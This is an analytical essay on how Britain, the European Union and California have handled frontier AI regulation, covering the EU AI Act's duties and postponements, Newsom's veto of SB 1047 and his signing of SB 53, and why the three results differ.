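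Reynolds was not dismissing the danger. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and ministers regularly praise the institute that does this testing. Reynolds fears that rules will make foreign developers stop supplying Britain, whereas American opponents of regulation fear that rules will slow down American developers.

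Officials fear that the institute could also lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator, according to reporting by The Guardian that Constantin cites. Narayan said the government had spent weeks working with the companies and Washington to keep that access. Sunak had wanted the institute to give ministers the knowledge they needed to make good laws, but its dependence on goodwill is now one of their reasons for not legislating.

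There is little evidence on whether regulation reduces access to AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece, cites GovAI research which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused its 7%. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the entire four-point difference, 89% of releases still reached the EU on time.

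Reynolds could answer that the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain, so companies will accept rules there that they would reject in a smaller market. Compulsory independent testing would also go further than the EU's requirements. These are reasonable objections to compulsory testing, but they are much weaker against a law requiring only the safety documents that companies already prepare for the EU and California. Labour's Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

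Ministers hear about these trade-offs mostly from the industry. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, against 28 for everyone outside the industry. The count comes from people with ties to ControlAI, and ministers who want investment would meet these companies anyway. It shows whom ministers met, but not whether the meetings changed their minds.

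The closest Britain has come to a binding rule is an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power supplies. The government proposed the amendment on 19 October 2026. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier. Smith, who opposes the clause, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse.

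The clause would not immediately create a testing duty. The government plans to consult the industry and set the details through secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. But the clause could give ministers some of the powers over developers that Reynolds was reluctant to seek in a frontier AI law. Trump's June order on testing was also about hacking. In both countries, the threat of attacks on essential services or banks prompted more government action than warnings about superintelligence did.

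### What the EU requires of frontier developers

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, largely to make AI safe in particular uses such as hiring and medical devices, and not out of fear of extinction. The Parliament later pressed for duties on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which the first draft had hardly covered.

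Companies lobbied hard over the EU's proposed rules for general-purpose AI models. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding duties for such models. France wanted to protect Mistral, a start-up advised by the former French digital minister Cédric O, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. After negotiators agreed on binding duties anyway, President Emmanuel Macron of France complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

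The final law has two levels. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must also:

- notify the Commission
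- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

This testing is mandatory, but the developer does it and does not need permission to release the model. The Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model, a power that the British committee found its own government lacked.

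In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the law.

### What the EU postponed

That same month, dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the main parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be "no stop the clock". But in November the Commission proposed postponing the law's rules for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This category has little to do with superintelligence.

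The Commission's reasons were that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and that it wanted simpler rules to make Europe more competitive. Two months earlier, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, had asked for a pause on the high-risk rules. In May 2026, the Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates and added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

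| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Applies |
| Duties on general-purpose models released since August 2025 | August 2025 | Applies, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| The same duties for models already on the market by then | August 2027 | Not yet due |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
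| Duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The EU therefore kept its frontier duties on schedule while delaying rules for more ordinary AI. The delayed rules would have fallen on thousands of European companies that build or use AI in their products, while most of the developers covered by the frontier duties are American. The schedule was consistent with both protecting European industry and preventing catastrophe, so it doesn't necessarily mean that EU leaders feared catastrophe more than discrimination in hiring.

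The EU did loosen its plans in another way that could affect frontier developers. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI sue for compensation, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as an attack that killed many people or caused $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

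The bill divided both the industry and the scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk and more than 100 employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Anthropic asked for changes and got some of them, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

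Newsom vetoed the bill without dismissing the danger. He wrote in his veto message that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to depend on how people used a model and to rest on better evidence. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had publicly expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

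On the day of the veto he asked Li and two other experts to help design better rules. Their final report, in June 2025, found that the evidence on weapons risks and loss of control had grown even since their March draft. They recommended more transparency, outside checks on companies' claims, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents.

### What changed in SB 53

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

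| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Write one, follow it and publish it |
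| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such limit |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, and more for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

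Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. SB 53 too singles out models by the size of their training run, and its revenue test leaves out small developers who might build something dangerous. If that objection had been his main reason for vetoing the first bill, he should have been reluctant to sign the second.

SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 would have. A developer has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks and follow its own policies, but the state can't stop a release. Anthropic endorsed the bill, since it already published most of the required information. OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53 as it had against SB 1047, though it asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU's code as complying with California's rules too. Some trade associations still objected, but when Newsom signed the bill he could say that it protected the public while letting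 the industry thrive.

The experts' report partly explains the change. It gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for, and Wiener built much of the bill around its recommendations. But the experts favoured outside checks, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote, so concern about the cost to companies probably mattered too.

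Federal politics had also changed. Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI. A Democratic governor considering a run for president could gain from filling the gap in federal regulation. SB 53 remains in force despite later federal attempts to override state AI laws.

### How state legislators coordinate

Wiener is one of nine Democratic state legislators in a private Signal chat group called "Frontier AI Legislators", according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. The New York legislator Alex Bores founded it. Its members, from seven states including California, New York, Illinois and Colorado, share bill texts and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said they had realised that lobbyists were going from state to state and sometimes "saying different things to different people".

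The group affected at least one law. Bores and his co-sponsor thought negotiations over New York's RAISE Act had weakened its section on outside audits. Members from other states worried that companies would treat that section as the most any later law should demand. Partly for that reason, Bores and his co-sponsor removed it and saved audits for a separate bill. Public records would not show this kind of elite influence, and the result is surprising because legislators who wanted stricter audits helped to remove a weak audit section.

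Axios heard about the group from its own members, who could have exaggerated its importance. The group has no Republicans, which limits what it can do in Republican-controlled states and may help opponents describe AI safety as a Democratic cause.

### Why the results differ

Public concern about catastrophe was fairly similar in all three places, so something else must explain most of the difference in strictness.

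| | Leaders' concern | Pressure to compete | Institutional limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak and Burnham's ministers warned about loss of control | Fear of losing access to foreign models | Ministers control most of Parliament's time, and most frontier developers are abroad | State testing by agreement, and no frontier AI law |
| European Union | Von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement | Fear that European companies will fall further behind | The Parliament and the member states must both agree | Mandatory testing for the most capable models, and delays for other uses |
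| California | Newsom said the state could not wait for a catastrophe | Fear of harming companies based in the state | The governor can veto bills, and Congress can override state law | A strict bill vetoed, and a disclosure law in force |

One likely explanation is bargaining power. Few companies want to give up the EU's market of about 450 million people, and leaving California would be expensive for the leading developers because many of their staff live there. Britain is a smaller market and depends on models from abroad, so its ministers have more reason to worry when a company threatens to stay away. This explanation fits all three results, but it is easy to come up with in hindsight.

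Political institutions explain the pattern about as well as bargaining position does. In California, one senator wrote both bills and got them through the legislature. In the EU, the Parliament could insist on duties that the French and German governments disliked. A British backbencher like Sobel has little hope of passing a bill that ministers oppose, however many colleagues sign a letter. Britain has both the weaker bargaining position and the tighter control by ministers, so we can't tell from its case which matters more.

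The cases also affect one another. Companies that had already agreed to the EU's code had less to do under SB 53, which may have softened their opposition to the bill. Britain's ministers base their decisions partly on what Washington does. The three cases are therefore weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. And since leaders in all three places expressed concern, comparing them can't show whether a government needs worried leaders to adopt frontier rules. The origins of the AI Act suggest that a strict law can at least begin for other reasons.

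California offers the clearest comparison because Governor Newsom considered two bills by the same author a year apart. He said both times that he took the danger seriously, and he accepted only the bill that burdened developers less. His concern may explain why he wanted a law, while the pressure on him helped determine how strict it was. But the evidence, the lobbying and national politics also changed during that year.

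Events in the EU may soon test Britain's argument about access. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. If it fines a large American company and new models still reach Europe about as quickly as before, Reynolds will find it harder to argue that a British law would cut the country off from them. If companies start to keep their best models out of Europe, his caution will look much more reasonable.
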